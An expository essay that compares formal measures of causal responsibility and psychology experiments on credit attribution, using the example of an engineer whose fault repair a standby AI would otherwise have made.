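Suppose the manager has a bonus to divide and wants a number for how much of the working release is due to the engineer. Computer scientists have proposed several formulas for this, most of them designed to assign blame, but nearly all of them also work for good outcomes. In the calculations below, the engineer's fix always works, and the standby AI would have repaired the fault with probability r = 0.99 if she had not. Her share of the release is 0, 0.01, about a half, or 1, depending on the formula.

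### Counting changes

The Halpern–Pearl definitions only sort events into causes and non-causes. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern added a *degree of responsibility*. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0, and a cause has degree

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of changes to the rest of the situation that would make the outcome depend on it. If Ann wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each vote has degree 1/6. If she wins by 6 to 5, each winning vote already mattered and has degree 1. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, report that several experimental studies have used a measure of this form.

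The release depends on the engineer's repair if we hold B, the variable for the AI's stepping in, at 0. B was already 0, so the number of changes needed, k, is 0, and her degree of responsibility is 1, however reliable the AI is. The AI, which was armed but did not step in, is not a cause and has a degree of 0. If both fixes had gone in at the same moment, the release would depend on hers only after we removed the AI's, so each would have a degree of 1/2.

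Counting changes does not work with the modified definition of 2015, because under it we change only the events we test. We can still get a graded measure if we divide 1 by the total number of variables that we change or hold fixed. The engineer then gets 1/2, because we change H and hold B fixed. With n AIs in a queue, each ready to step in if everyone before it has failed, we have to hold all n idle, so she gets 1/(n + 1).

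By that count, a company that kept nine AIs on standby would cut her share to 1/10, although she did the same work and the AIs did nothing. The company could also restore her share to 1/2 by describing all nine with a single variable, "some AI repaired the fault". Her share is also 1/2 if she ties with one AI, because we then have to change both fixes. Counting only the changes is a better measure of productive authorship, because it distinguishes an AI that repaired the fault alongside her from one that stayed idle.

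### The difference she makes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from probabilities. They measure how far an act a raises the chance of an outcome φ, compared with an alternative a′:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

The release works with probability 1 if the engineer repairs the fault and 0.99 if she does nothing. So δ = 0.01, or 1 − r in general. Over 500 such mornings, her 500 repairs would save about five releases.

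The probabilities are those the person had before acting, or those she ought to have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings about a drug, and judge him by what he would have believed if he had read them. If nobody told the engineer about the AI, she could reasonably believe that the release depended on her, and δ is 1. If the company sent a notice that she didn't bother to open, δ is 0.01.

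Blame also depends on what the alternative would have cost. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and he did nothing. His δ for Tom's death is 1, but few people would blame him. To allow for this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner multiply δ by

(N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

where c is the expected cost of an act and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less the costs matter. A person's degree of blameworthiness is the highest result for any alternative she had.

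Suppose the engineer stays at home, the AI fails, and the release fails too. Her absence raised the chance of failure by 0.01. If the repair would have cost her a fifth of N more than staying at home, her blameworthiness is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. On the morning when she does repair the fault, her score for the working release stays at 0.01, because doing nothing would have cost less and so the cost term makes no difference.

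That score comes from a formula for blame, and praise works differently. If Bob could have shot Tom and did not, the formula gives him a score of 1 for Tom's being alive, which is too much credit for not killing him. For praise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare an act only with a default, which is usually doing nothing but can be whatever people expect. If everyone expects the engineer to repair faults because it is her job, the default is the repair, and the difference she makes falls from 0.01 to 0. They also want praise to rise with the cost of the act. Their published formula for this exceeds 1 whenever the act costs more than the default, so it needs correcting before use.

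They also give no praise for an outcome that the person did not intend. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if she would not have acted had her act made no difference to it. The doubt about the engineer's motives therefore affects her praise. Suppose she values a working release at 1,000 and the burden of the repair at −20. With the AI on standby, the repair raises the expected value of the release by only 10, which is less than the burden. Suppose she makes the repair anyway, and would have made it even with the release guaranteed. Then she wanted something else, such as the pleasure of the work, so her praise for the working release is 0.

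### Sharing the release with an idle AI

Measuring separately the difference each person makes gives strange results in groups. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe a hundred fishermen on a lake where all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish. Each man expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too, and the fish die. None of them made much difference, so each has a blameworthiness close to 0, although together they are clearly to blame. A similar problem arises with credit for the engineer and the AI, because the release could easily have happened without either one, but not if both had been missing.

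Friedenberg and Halpern first score every group by how much its members could have changed the chance of the outcome by coordinating, with a discount for the cost. They then divide the whole group's score among its members using the *Shapley value*, a formula from cooperative game theory. Each member's share is the amount they add to the score when they join the group, averaged over every order in which the members could join. The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that this is the only rule under which the shares add up to the group's score, renaming the members changes nothing, and a member who adds at least as much to every group in one case as in another gets at least as large a share in the first case.

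To apply this to the engineer, we ignore costs and ask how far each group could have lowered the chance of a working release:

- The engineer alone could have lowered it by 0.01, by doing nothing.
- The AI alone could not have lowered it, because she had already repaired the fault.
- Together they could have lowered it by 1.

The Shapley value measures the human's share by averaging what she adds to the probability of the outcome when she joins before the AI and when she joins after it. Suppose she is certain to produce the outcome, and the AI would have produced it without her on 99 mornings in 100. She adds 1 if she joins first and 0.01 if she joins second, so her share is 0.505. The AI adds 0.99 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so its share is 0.495. In general, if the AI would have worked with probability r, her share is 1 − r/2 and the AI's is r/2. This is equivalent to giving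 each of them half the credit on mornings when the AI would have worked and giving her all of it on the others.

An AI that did nothing gets a Shapley value of 0.495, almost half the credit, because we treat its standing instruction to step in as its action. Inactivity alone does not earn this credit, since an engineer who stays at home while the AI repairs the fault gets 0 and the AI gets 0.99. If we enter only what the AI did that morning, which was nothing, then the engineer could have made the release fail by herself, so she gets 1 and the AI gets 0. Whoever describes the actions therefore decides whether being ready counts as a contribution before the Shapley value is calculated.

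A person's share also depends on the cost to her of acting differently. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill. When the cost to one member of changing her vote falls from 2,000 to 500, her share of the blame rises from about 0.073 to 0.120, while the committee's total stays at 0.390. By the same logic, an engineer who could easily have stayed at home would get more credit for the release than one who would have lost her job for doing so.

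Friedenberg and Halpern also report an objection to the condition that the shares must add up. The philosopher D. E. Cooper compared a group to a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a fixed amount in each. This is a good objection for close teamwork, but it does not apply to the engineer's case because the engineer's work never mixed with the AI's.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Shapley value where actions have uncertain results. In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first would have stopped with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. For each group of cars, Mu and Najib calculate the probability of a crash if that group had kept to its strategy while everyone else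 did their best to prevent it. This probability is 1 for both cars, 0.6 for the first alone, 0.2 for the second alone and 0.12 for neither. The first car's share is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first was better able to stop.

A working release is certain if the engineer keeps to her plan, has probability 0.99 if only the AI does, and is impossible if both try to prevent it. The engineer's share of the responsibility is therefore 0.505 and the AI's is 0.495, as before. Mu and Najib also have a yes-or-no test, which an agent passes if adding its strategy to some group turns an outcome that might not happen into a guaranteed one. The engineer passes, but the AI fails at r = 0.99 because it cannot guarantee a working release. It would pass at r = 1. So at r = 0.99 the AI has almost half the responsibility by the first measure and none by the yes-or-no test.

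For desirable outcomes, they suggest one could instead assume that everyone outside the group does their best to *bring about* the outcome. Both shares then become 0. The engineer would get 0 even if there were no AI, because the calculation without her contribution assumes that she would have repaired the fault anyway. The total cannot be above 0, since it is the actual probability of the outcome minus the best probability anybody could have achieved. This version measures how far people fell short, so the original is better for credit.

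Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* that the Shapley value can assign more blame to people who contribute more to a task. It seems right for them to get more credit, but the problem in the engineer's case is that half the credit goes to an agent that did no work.

Their own extension to human–AI teams compares whole policies by measuring how much more often a team makes wrong decisions than a human working alone would, then discounting the result for any gain in efficiency. A standby AI that cannot damage a sound program adds no failures, so installing it gets a blame of 0 unless it makes the engineer careless. The formula covers only bad outcomes, so it gives her no score for a working release.

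When a particular failure would also have happened if the human had acted alone, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin hold her responsible if the AI had asked for her help. If it had not asked, they hold responsible both the AI and whoever designed its procedure for asking for help, even though asking would have changed nothing. They judge the AI by how it ought to behave, and no measure of the difference it made to the outcome would give this result.

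### When nobody is responsible

Other researchers ask only whether someone is responsible, not to what degree. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines a person as *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if, at some point beforehand, she had a strategy that would have guaranteed the opposite whatever anyone else did. Launching certain American nuclear missiles, for example, requires the president to give an order and two officers to turn their keys together. After a launch, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. But if the president fails to order a launch after an attack, nobody is responsible for the missiles not being launched, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch alone.

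Naumov and Tao call the set of outcomes for which no single agent is responsible a *responsibility gap*. (Other writers use the phrase for decisions made by machines that cannot bear moral responsibility.)

The working release falls into such a gap. The engineer could not have guaranteed a failure, because the AI would have stepped in. Once she had repaired the fault, the AI could not have made the release fail either. If we treat chance like another agent, even an AI that works on only one morning in a hundred would prevent her from guaranteeing a failure, although the outcome would then depend almost entirely on her.

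The engineer is responsible if she could have disarmed the AI, because she could then have prevented a working release by switching it off and going home. Naumov and Tao prove more generally that, when everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure has no gap exactly when every possible course of events includes a moment at which one agent could have guaranteed either result. They call this an *elected dictatorship*. An engineer with an off switch has that power from the start, since she can guarantee a working release by repairing the fault and a failed one by disarming the AI and leaving. This is an odd basis for authorship, because it depends on a switch she had no reason to use.

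The switch should not count if she has never heard of it. Naumov and Tao make a similar point about Bob, who loses by drawing the shorter of two straws. He could have won by drawing the other, but he did not know which was longer, so it seems wrong to hold him responsible for losing.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, look for someone to hold responsible for the gap itself. Two factories each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 are enough to kill the fish in a river. The second factory decides after learning what the first did. If the first dumps its pollutant, the fish die whatever the second does, and nobody is counterfactually responsible. But the first could have held back, and the second would then have been responsible for any deaths. The first factory is therefore *second-order responsible*: it is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. Jiang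 and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in a known order, somebody is always responsible at some level no higher than n.

The engineer is in the position of the first factory. If she had left the fault, the AI could have let the release fail, so the AI would have been responsible for the release working. By making the repair herself, she ensured that nobody was responsible for that, which makes her second-order responsible for the working release. This conclusion depends on treating the AI as an agent that could be responsible for something. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), by the same two researchers, suggests that for now the responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

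These papers take their definition from a principle that Frankfurt stated in his 1969 paper in order to refute it. Their version is stricter, because it requires the power to guarantee a different outcome, not just to act differently. Under their version, Betty, the saboteur whose avalanche came just before a natural one, would not be responsible for destroying the camp.

The definition is still useful for designing procedures because it identifies the outcomes that no single person can prevent, which a company may want to know before it arms an AI. That does not make it a test of whether the engineer deserves credit.

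Jiang and Naumov mention an alternative that fits the engineer's case better. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone, but each guaranteed his death by refusing. Logicians call this responsibility for *seeing to it* that something happens. The engineer saw to it that the release worked, because her repair guaranteed it whatever the AI did.

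### Averaging over many mornings

Douer and Meyer think that designers need to know how much a person will contribute over many future cases, and that the degree of responsibility is of little help because it looks back at one known set of actions. Their main example is a weapon system that classifies targets and leaves a human to decide whether to fire. They use *entropy*, which measures in bits how uncertain a result is. Something that never varies has an entropy of 0 bits, and the toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The human's responsibility for a result Z is

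Resp(Z) = entropy of Z once we know what the automation did / entropy of Z

The ratio is 0 if the automation determines the result and 1 if the result is independent of the automation. Douer and Meyer conclude that the human's responsibility is often low even when she performs major functions, so a promise to keep a human in the loop can be misleading. A person who has the final say but nearly always follows a good classifier adds little to the result.

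If the engineer repairs the fault every morning, the release always works, so there is no uncertainty about the outcome. The numerator and the denominator are both 0, which makes the ratio undefined. The same happens if the AI never fails, whatever she does.

To get a number we have to let the outcome vary. Suppose she stays away at random on half of all mornings, so that one release in 200 fails. The entropy of the outcome is then about 0.045 bits. Suppose also that we know each morning whether the AI is working. On 99 mornings in 100 it is, and no uncertainty remains. On the other one, the outcome depends on whether she comes in, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.01 bits, and her responsibility is 0.01/0.045, or about 0.22. With no AI it would be 1. Her responsibility falls towards 0 as r approaches 1, and is undefined at r = 1.

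Even the figure of 0.22 depends on what we count as knowledge about the automation. If we also count what the AI found when it inspected the program, and whether any fix it made worked, then we know whether the release works. Her responsibility is then 0, even though the AI found her repair on the mornings when she came in.

This ratio measures counterfactual authorship averaged over many mornings. In that respect it resembles *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's choices can affect what happens next. The ratio is more useful for deciding how to set up the AI than for dividing a bonus after one release.

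### Causing the outcome and knowing it

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, develops his definition by comparing it with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's and with an earlier one by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. He takes for granted that the person controlled what she did, and adds two conditions:

- Causal condition: her act caused the outcome.
- Epistemic condition: she believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made *her causing it* less likely.

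For the causal condition, Beckers uses his own *counterfactual NESS* test, where NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The act must have belonged to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the next event on a path to the outcome, but would not have been enough without the act. The same must hold for each later step on the path. There must also be an alternative act that would not have caused the outcome along that path or any part of it. The engineer's repair passes the test, with staying at home as the alternative that would not have been a cause.

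Beckers rejects the modified Halpern–Pearl definition because of a variant of the example with the prisoner and the loaded gun that nobody fired. In the office version, nobody installs the spare patch, and the AI makes the repair only because the installer is off. The modified definition counts the spare patch as part of a cause of the working release, because the release would have failed if the installer had been on and the patch had been missing. Beckers thinks this must be wrong, since the patch was never used.

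He objects that Braham and van Hees describe people by their strategies and link the strategies to the outcome in a single equation. In a Frankfurt case, Black's plan to step in then counts as a cause alongside what Jones did. In the model "O = H or A", the same approach makes the idle AI a cause and gives it a Shapley value of 0.495.

Braham and van Hees also require a person to minimise the chance that she *causes* a bad outcome. Beckers describes two assassins with switches connected to a bomb. The second thinks that the first will turn his switch on with probability 0.6, which would set off the bomb. He turns on his own switch and makes the explosion certain. Because of how the detonators are wired, his chance of causing the explosion is only 0.4, compared with 0.6 if he had left his switch off. This condition would excuse him because he minimised his chance of being a cause, even though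 he knowingly made the explosion more likely.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look only at the chance of the outcome, which gives a bad result for a firing squad. If each of ten soldiers is certain that the others will shoot, none changes the chance that the victim dies, so none is responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable and adds the second half of his epistemic condition to avoid it. That half applies to each soldier because he could have refused to be a cause of the death without making it more likely.

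The engineer meets both conditions. At r = 0.99 her repair makes a working release slightly more likely. At r = 1 it makes no difference to the chance, but it does make her a cause. Her degree of responsibility has two parts:

d = (rise in the chance of the outcome) + α × (rise in the chance of causing it)

Her repair raises the chance of a working release by 0.01 and the chance that she causes one from 0 to 1, so d = 0.01 + α. If she had never heard of the AI, d would be 1 + α.

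Beckers leaves the weight α open. Setting it to 0 gives Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's figure of 0.01, and if α is much larger than 0.01, it makes up nearly all of her score. The manager therefore has to decide how much it matters that she made the repair when an AI would almost certainly have made it. The 0.01 corresponds to thanking her for protecting the release, and α to thanking her for doing the job.

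The second part needs care when applied to good outcomes, because a soldier has a clear reason to avoid being one of the causes of a death, but it is less obvious that anyone deserves praise for making sure that she, and not a machine, caused something good. Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than praise, which would also depend on how good the outcome was and how much effort or sacrifice it took.

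### The results side by side

In the table, the AI was ready but did nothing. The scores that count held variables assume that it would have worked that morning.

| Measure | Her score at r = 0.99 | Her score at r = 1 | The idle AI's score at r = 0.99 | Authorship it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility, counting changes | 1 | 1 | 0 | Productive |
| The same, also counting held variables | 1/2, or 1/(n + 1) with n backups | 1/2, or 1/(n + 1) | 0 | Productive, diluted by the number of backups |
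| Difference in probability | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | Counterfactual |
| Shapley value, in both group versions | 0.505 | 0.5 | 0.495 | A mixture of doing the work and being ready to do it |
| Shapley value, if outsiders help | 0 | 0 | 0 | None; it measures falling short |
| Comparison of human–AI policies | No score for a good outcome | No score | No score | None here; it measures added failures |
| Strategy to guarantee the opposite | Not responsible, unless she could disarm the AI | The same | Not responsible | Counterfactual, in a very strict form |
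| Entropy ratio (ResQu) | No value if she always makes the repair; 0.22 if she misses half the mornings and we know only the AI's working order | No value | No separate score | Counterfactual, averaged over many mornings |
| Beckers's degree of responsibility | 0.01 + α | α | 0 | Productive and counterfactual, with the part of moral authorship that depends on her beliefs |

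## What people judge and do when a replacement is ready

Instead of using a formula, the manager could ask people how much credit they would give the engineer. Psychologists have run similar experiments, in which they describe a job, show who did it and who else could have done it, and ask participants to rate the responsibility of the person who did it from 0 to 100. On average, participants take some credit away from a person who was easy to replace but leave her most of it, and a sizeable minority take none away.

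### The shipbuilders

*If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) describes an imaginary village where carpenters, blacksmiths and tailors build ships together. Each ship needs one person from each trade. If the first carpenter is too busy, the village asks the next one, and so on. In each trial of the first two experiments, three people have built a ship, each playing an equal part. Participants see how many others in the village practise each trade, then rate how responsible each builder is for the ship.

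To predict the ratings, Wu and Gerstenberg calculate the chance that someone else would have stepped in if the builder had said no:

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here n is the number of other people in the trade, and each p is the probability that one of them would have agreed to help. The product is the chance that all of them would have refused. With three others, replaceability is 0.98 if each is free with probability 0.75, and 0.58 if each is free with probability 0.25. The *counterfactual replacement model* predicts that responsibility falls in a straight line as replaceability rises. The formula does not fix the slope of that line, which has to come from the ratings.

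The first experiment varied the number of replacements from zero to three. Fifty people judged the builders, and another 50 judged gears in a machine, where a spare gear of the same colour could replace a broken one. Ratings fell as the number of replacements rose, and the first replacement made the biggest difference. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.99 for builders and 0.96 for gears. These correlations are less impressive because there were only four levels of replacement and Wu and Gerstenberg chose the value of p that best fitted the ratings.

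Simpler explanations would also produce a falling curve. Participants might just have counted the people in the village. Wu and Gerstenberg point out that Chockler and Halpern's measure, which counts changes, gives a similar curve, since every replacement would have to become unavailable before the builder mattered. (With a variable for whether a replacement stepped in, like B in the engineer's case, the curve would be flat.)

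The second experiment therefore also showed participants how busy each replacement was. A builder with four mostly free replacements got an average rating of 63.3, and one with four busy replacements got 69.5, so participants considered the replacements' availability as well as their number. The model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.91 for builders and 0.92 for gears. But for gears, a version that ignored differences in availability did almost as well.

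In the third experiment, which showed two contributors at a time instead of three, 100 Stanford undergraduates were also told how busy the actual builder had been, or how brittle the actual gear was. This tested a rival theory, *counterfactual potency*, in which credit depends on how easily we can imagine the person not acting, multiplied by how likely failure would then have been. On that theory, a builder who was almost certain to turn up deserves less credit, because her absence is hard to imagine. The ratings did not support this. Reliable gears got considerably more credit than brittle ones, and the builder's availability had no clear effect. Replaceability again lowered the ratings. So an engineer known for fixing every fault would probably not lose credit for being dependable.

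Participants disagreed in ways the averages don't show. Wu and Gerstenberg compared their model with one in which everyone who did part of the job is equally responsible, regardless of who else was available. The second model best described 18 of the 50 people who judged builders in the first experiment, 17 in the second and 10 in the third. One participant wrote of the three builders, "They all had the same importance."

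The original paper reported that participants were randomly assigned to judge either builders or gears. But according to Wu and Gerstenberg's *Corrigendum to ‘If not me, then who?’* (2025), the first 50 participants in each experiment judged builders and the next 50 judged gears. This weakens any comparison between people and objects, such as the finding that gears got lower ratings in the second experiment. It does not affect the main result, because every participant rated contributors with different numbers of replacements.

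### A rating for the engineer

With a single standby AI, the formula reduces to r, the AI's reliability. If r = 0.99, the engineer is about as replaceable as a carpenter who has four colleagues, each free three-quarters of the time. The formula gives 0.996 for the carpenter.

Nobody in these experiments judged a standby AI, but we can estimate its effect by putting 0.99 into the lines that Wu and Gerstenberg fitted to the builders' ratings. Arming the AI lowers the engineer's rating from 88 to 60, or by about a third, on the line from the first experiment. Her rating falls from 77 to 64 on the second line and by about 15 points on the third, a loss of about a fifth or less in each case.

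Two of the measures in the previous section also fall linearly as r rises from 0 to 0.99. The difference she makes to the probability of a working release, 1 − r, falls from 1 to 0.01, and her Shapley value, 1 − r/2, falls from 1 to about a half. The builders' ratings fall less steeply than either. The comparison is rough because ratings aren't shares of a total, so three builders can each get 88 for the same ship.

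I can also estimate α from the ratings. This is the weight given to her having caused the outcome, and Beckers leaves its value open. Her score is 1 + α without an AI and 0.01 + α with one. If people's ratings are proportional to these scores, α is about 2 in the first experiment and about 5 in the second. People would then give at least twice as much weight to her causing the outcome as to the outcome's depending on her. I don't put much faith in the exact numbers, but setting α to 0, so that only the difference in probability counts, fits the ratings very badly.

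The task may exaggerate the effect of the backup because participants rated several builders at once. In the first experiment, the builders differed only in how many replacements they had, so anyone who wanted to rate them differently had no other basis for doing so. A manager who looks at one engineer and one finished release can't make that comparison.

The model also doesn't distinguish between kinds of backup. Wu and Gerstenberg say a replacement could be a machine, such as an automatic sewing machine in place of a tailor, but only the replacement's chance of success enters the formula. A brick wall and a fielder who never drops a catch would therefore reduce credit equally, which Collins denied.

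### Help that nobody needed

A person's contribution can also be superfluous because the job would have gone well even if nobody had replaced her. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg showed participants a red character trying to reach a star before time ran out. A blue character could move boxes out of red's way or into it. In two of the scenarios, red succeeded, and participants thought blue had meant to help and had worked about equally hard in both. They held blue less responsible for the success in the scenario where red could have reached the star alone.

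In the first experiment, the following equation fitted the ratings:

responsibility = 2.7 + 0.69 × intention + 0.25 × difference

Intention is how strongly blue seemed to want the outcome that occurred, and difference is how likely it was that the outcome would have been different without blue. Both run from 0 to 100. Blue therefore loses 25 points if red would certainly have succeeded anyway, compared with if red would certainly have failed. In a second experiment, where the characters tried to anticipate each other's moves, the loss was 55 points, about twice the largest drop for the builders.

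These results are compatible with those for the builders because the two kinds of redundancy are different. Red needed no help, whereas the ship needed a carpenter, even if any carpenter would do. The engineer is in the carpenter's position, since somebody had to fix the fault. She would be in blue's position if the program would have run without a repair. If people treat these cases differently, blue's larger losses are a poor guide to how much she would lose because of a standby AI.

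People gave intention the larger weight in the first experiment, and they gave Blue little credit for a success it had tried to prevent. The AI could therefore affect the engineer's rating indirectly, by making people wonder whether she fixed the fault for the customers or for herself.

Effort predicts people's judgments less well than intention does. When Wu and colleagues replaced intention with effort in their equation, the equation's correlation with the ratings dropped from 0.93 to 0.74, since blue could work just as hard to block red as to help. Effort may still matter when everyone knows what a person was trying to do. Xiang and colleagues (2023), whom Wu and Gerstenberg cite, report that both actual and counterfactual effort contribute to judgments of responsibility in joint tasks. If an engineer works less hard because an AI is ready to take over, she could lose credit both for the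 reduced effort and for being replaceable.

### Keeping the act and changing the background

All these tests concern what would have happened without the person. We can also ask whether her act would still have produced the outcome in different circumstances. If so, the link between act and outcome is *robust*. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues, 2020) tested whether robustness affects how people judge someone's responsibility.

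In one experiment, job candidates have three days to prepare for an exam on either algorithms or cryptography. A candidate who studies both topics has a 50 per cent chance of passing either exam. A candidate who studies only one has a 70 per cent chance if the exam is on that topic and a 30 per cent chance if it is not. If the topics are equally likely, both strategies give a 50 per cent chance overall. A second set of candidates studies for five days and has higher chances of passing, but the two strategies are again equal overall.

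Twenty students rated candidates who had succeeded in an exam on cryptography. Those who had studied both topics were rated 69.8 on average, and those who had gambled on studying only cryptography were rated 52.8. In earlier experiments about footballers, participants similarly gave more credit to a player who curved a free kick around the defenders than to one who shot straight at them and relied on a gap, even when the two scored equally often. The exam candidates were equally able, whereas the footballers might have differed in skill.

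In a follow-up with 60 students, half rated how responsible the candidates were for passing and half rated how far their studying had *caused* them to pass. Candidates who had studied both topics were rated more responsible than those who had gambled, but their studying was rated less of a cause, at 63.6 against 76.4. In Grinfeld and colleagues' explanation, people judge responsibility by what the candidate knew beforehand and causation by the exam that actually took place, for which three days of cryptography was the better preparation.

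This makes it risky to use the shipbuilders' ratings to settle the arguments about causation. Participants thought a replaceable carpenter was less *responsible* for the ship, but they might still have said she was just as much a cause of it.

The engineer's repair is robust with respect to the AI because it works whether the AI is armed, broken or switched off. If people judge by robustness alone, she should keep her full rating at every value of r, but if they judge by replaceability, her rating should fall as r rises. The two tests can disagree because a backup makes the release depend less on her without making her repair depend more on luck. No experiment here varied robustness and replaceability at once, so we do not know how people would combine them.

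In the exam experiment, the kind of backup may also have mattered. After rating the candidates, the 20 students rated them again in a version where the head of recruitment, instead of the computer, chose the topic, and the ratings fell. A human backup may therefore take away more credit than software does. But everyone saw the computer version first, so the order of the questions could also explain the drop.

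### When the other party is an AI

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (2024), Tsirtsis, Gomez Rodriguez and Gerstenberg had 50 people judge commutes in a car that either a human or an AI could drive. Only the human knows about road closures, only the AI knows about current traffic, and neither knows about accidents. At some point the AI asks the human who should drive the rest of the way, and the human decides.

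The car arrives at work late in all 16 commutes in the experiment. The commutes form eight matched pairs. Within each pair, the car takes the same route and the human makes the same decision, and the only difference is whether one spot on the map is congested. As a result, the opposite decision would have got the car to work on time in one commute of each pair but not in the other.

On average, participants held the human 6.48 points more responsible when the opposite decision would have succeeded. The 95 per cent interval ran from −0.75 to 13.78, so the true effect could be zero. Tsirtsis and colleagues call the effect moderate, but I would call the evidence for it suggestive.

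They also fitted a model that combines the chance that the opposite decision would have worked with how reasonable that decision looked when the human made the choice. The model's correlation with the average ratings of the human was 0.83, against 0.38 for a model based only on how long the human drove. But how reasonable the opposite decision looked predicted the ratings almost as well by itself as the full model did, while the chance that it would have worked was the worst of the six predictors they compared. The high correlation is therefore weaker support for counterfactual thinking than it first appears. People seem to have judged the human mainly for choosing badly, and only slightly for missing a chance to arrive on time.

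Driving time alone had a correlation of 0.96 with participants' ratings of the AI, compared with 0.64 for a model based on what would have happened without the AI. These ratings varied little from trial to trial, so there was little variation to explain, and 21 of the 50 participants also judged the human mainly by driving time. Still, if people judge an AI by what it actually did, they should give very little credit to an AI that did nothing, far less than its Shapley value of 0.495.

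Some of these commutes come close to the engineer's case because the AI was available but unused. The eight pairs differed in who drove first, whether the driver changed, and whether the human's decision was sensible. If every combination appeared once, in two of the pairs the human started driving, turned down the AI's offer and drove the whole way. However, Tsirtsis and colleagues analysed these pairs together with the others. The AI in them was also not a standby AI, since it would not have taken over to prevent a late arrival.

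*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) asked about harm instead of a missed deadline, using stories in which a human and an AI both play a part in hacking bank accounts. When the human asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, participants rated the AI at 80 as a cause and the human at 42. In a second study, when the human ordered the hacking, participants rated the human at 82 and the AI at 62. They did not think the losses in that case depended more on one than on the other, so their causal ratings were not just graded but-for judgments.

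A third study swapped the roles. When an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack, participants rated the human about 92 and the AI about 26. In the second study, they had rated the AI that chose to hack about 80 and the human who asked it for money 51. People apparently see a human as more of a cause than an AI in the same role, at least when the human does the hacking.

Under the replacement model, a colleague and an AI that are equally reliable reduce the engineer's credit by the same amount. Carro and Lagnado's results give some reason to doubt this, but they do not show which would reduce it more. Observers might deduct less for an AI because they see it as less of an author, or more because they see it as part of the building, like the wall behind the cricketer.

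The way the AI is described may also affect people's causal judgments. In Carro and Lagnado's fifth study, the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Participants gave the human who had asked only for money a causal rating of 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because the ratings came from separate studies whose participants had average ages of about 45 and 38. A company might similarly reduce its engineer's apparent causal share by describing the standby AI as several systems.

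### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Observers' ratings do not show how people act when they know someone could replace them. The best-known evidence comes from a 2013 experiment in which the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people money in exchange for the death of a mouse. According to Wu and Gerstenberg, more participants accepted when the decision was part of a market trade than when they decided alone. Traders can tell themselves that if they do not buy or sell, someone else will. Participants also felt less responsible for the death when more people could have taken their place.

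But markets differ from private decisions in more than replacement. For example, each trade needs a partner, whose agreement may make the deal seem more acceptable. Comparing trading with deciding alone therefore cannot by itself show how much of the effect is due to replacement.

The replacement formula shows why the excuse is tempting. Suppose ten other traders could replace someone who refuses, and each would do so with a probability of 0.2. The chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. A trader who refuses then has only an 11 per cent chance of saving the mouse, even though most of the others would probably refuse too. Every trader can use the same argument, and each one who accepts it makes a replacement more likely for the rest.

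An engineer who says "if I don't fix it, the AI will" is relying on the same arithmetic, but the AI's reliability stays at 0.99 however many other engineers use the same excuse to give up. She is also excusing herself for leaving a good thing undone rather than for doing a bad one. Her prediction about the release is sound, since it will be wrong only one morning in a hundred.

Whether a backup would make her *feel* less responsible is a separate question. In the classic finding, bystanders each feel less responsible for helping when more of them are present. Wu and Gerstenberg note that this cannot be because each person makes less difference to the outcome, since if nobody helps, any one of them could have changed it. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) propose that judgments of responsibility reflect both whether a person's act, looking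 back, made a difference to the outcome (whether she was *pivotal*) and whether the outcome seemed to depend on her before anyone acted (whether she was *critical*).

A bystander is pivotal but not very critical, while the engineer with a reliable AI as backup is neither, so on this account she should feel even less responsible. But bystanders usually do not know whether anyone else will act or whose job it is. The engineer knows both, and being assigned the repair may sustain her sense of responsibility. Lagnado and colleagues note that people's prior duties also influence how others judge them afterwards.

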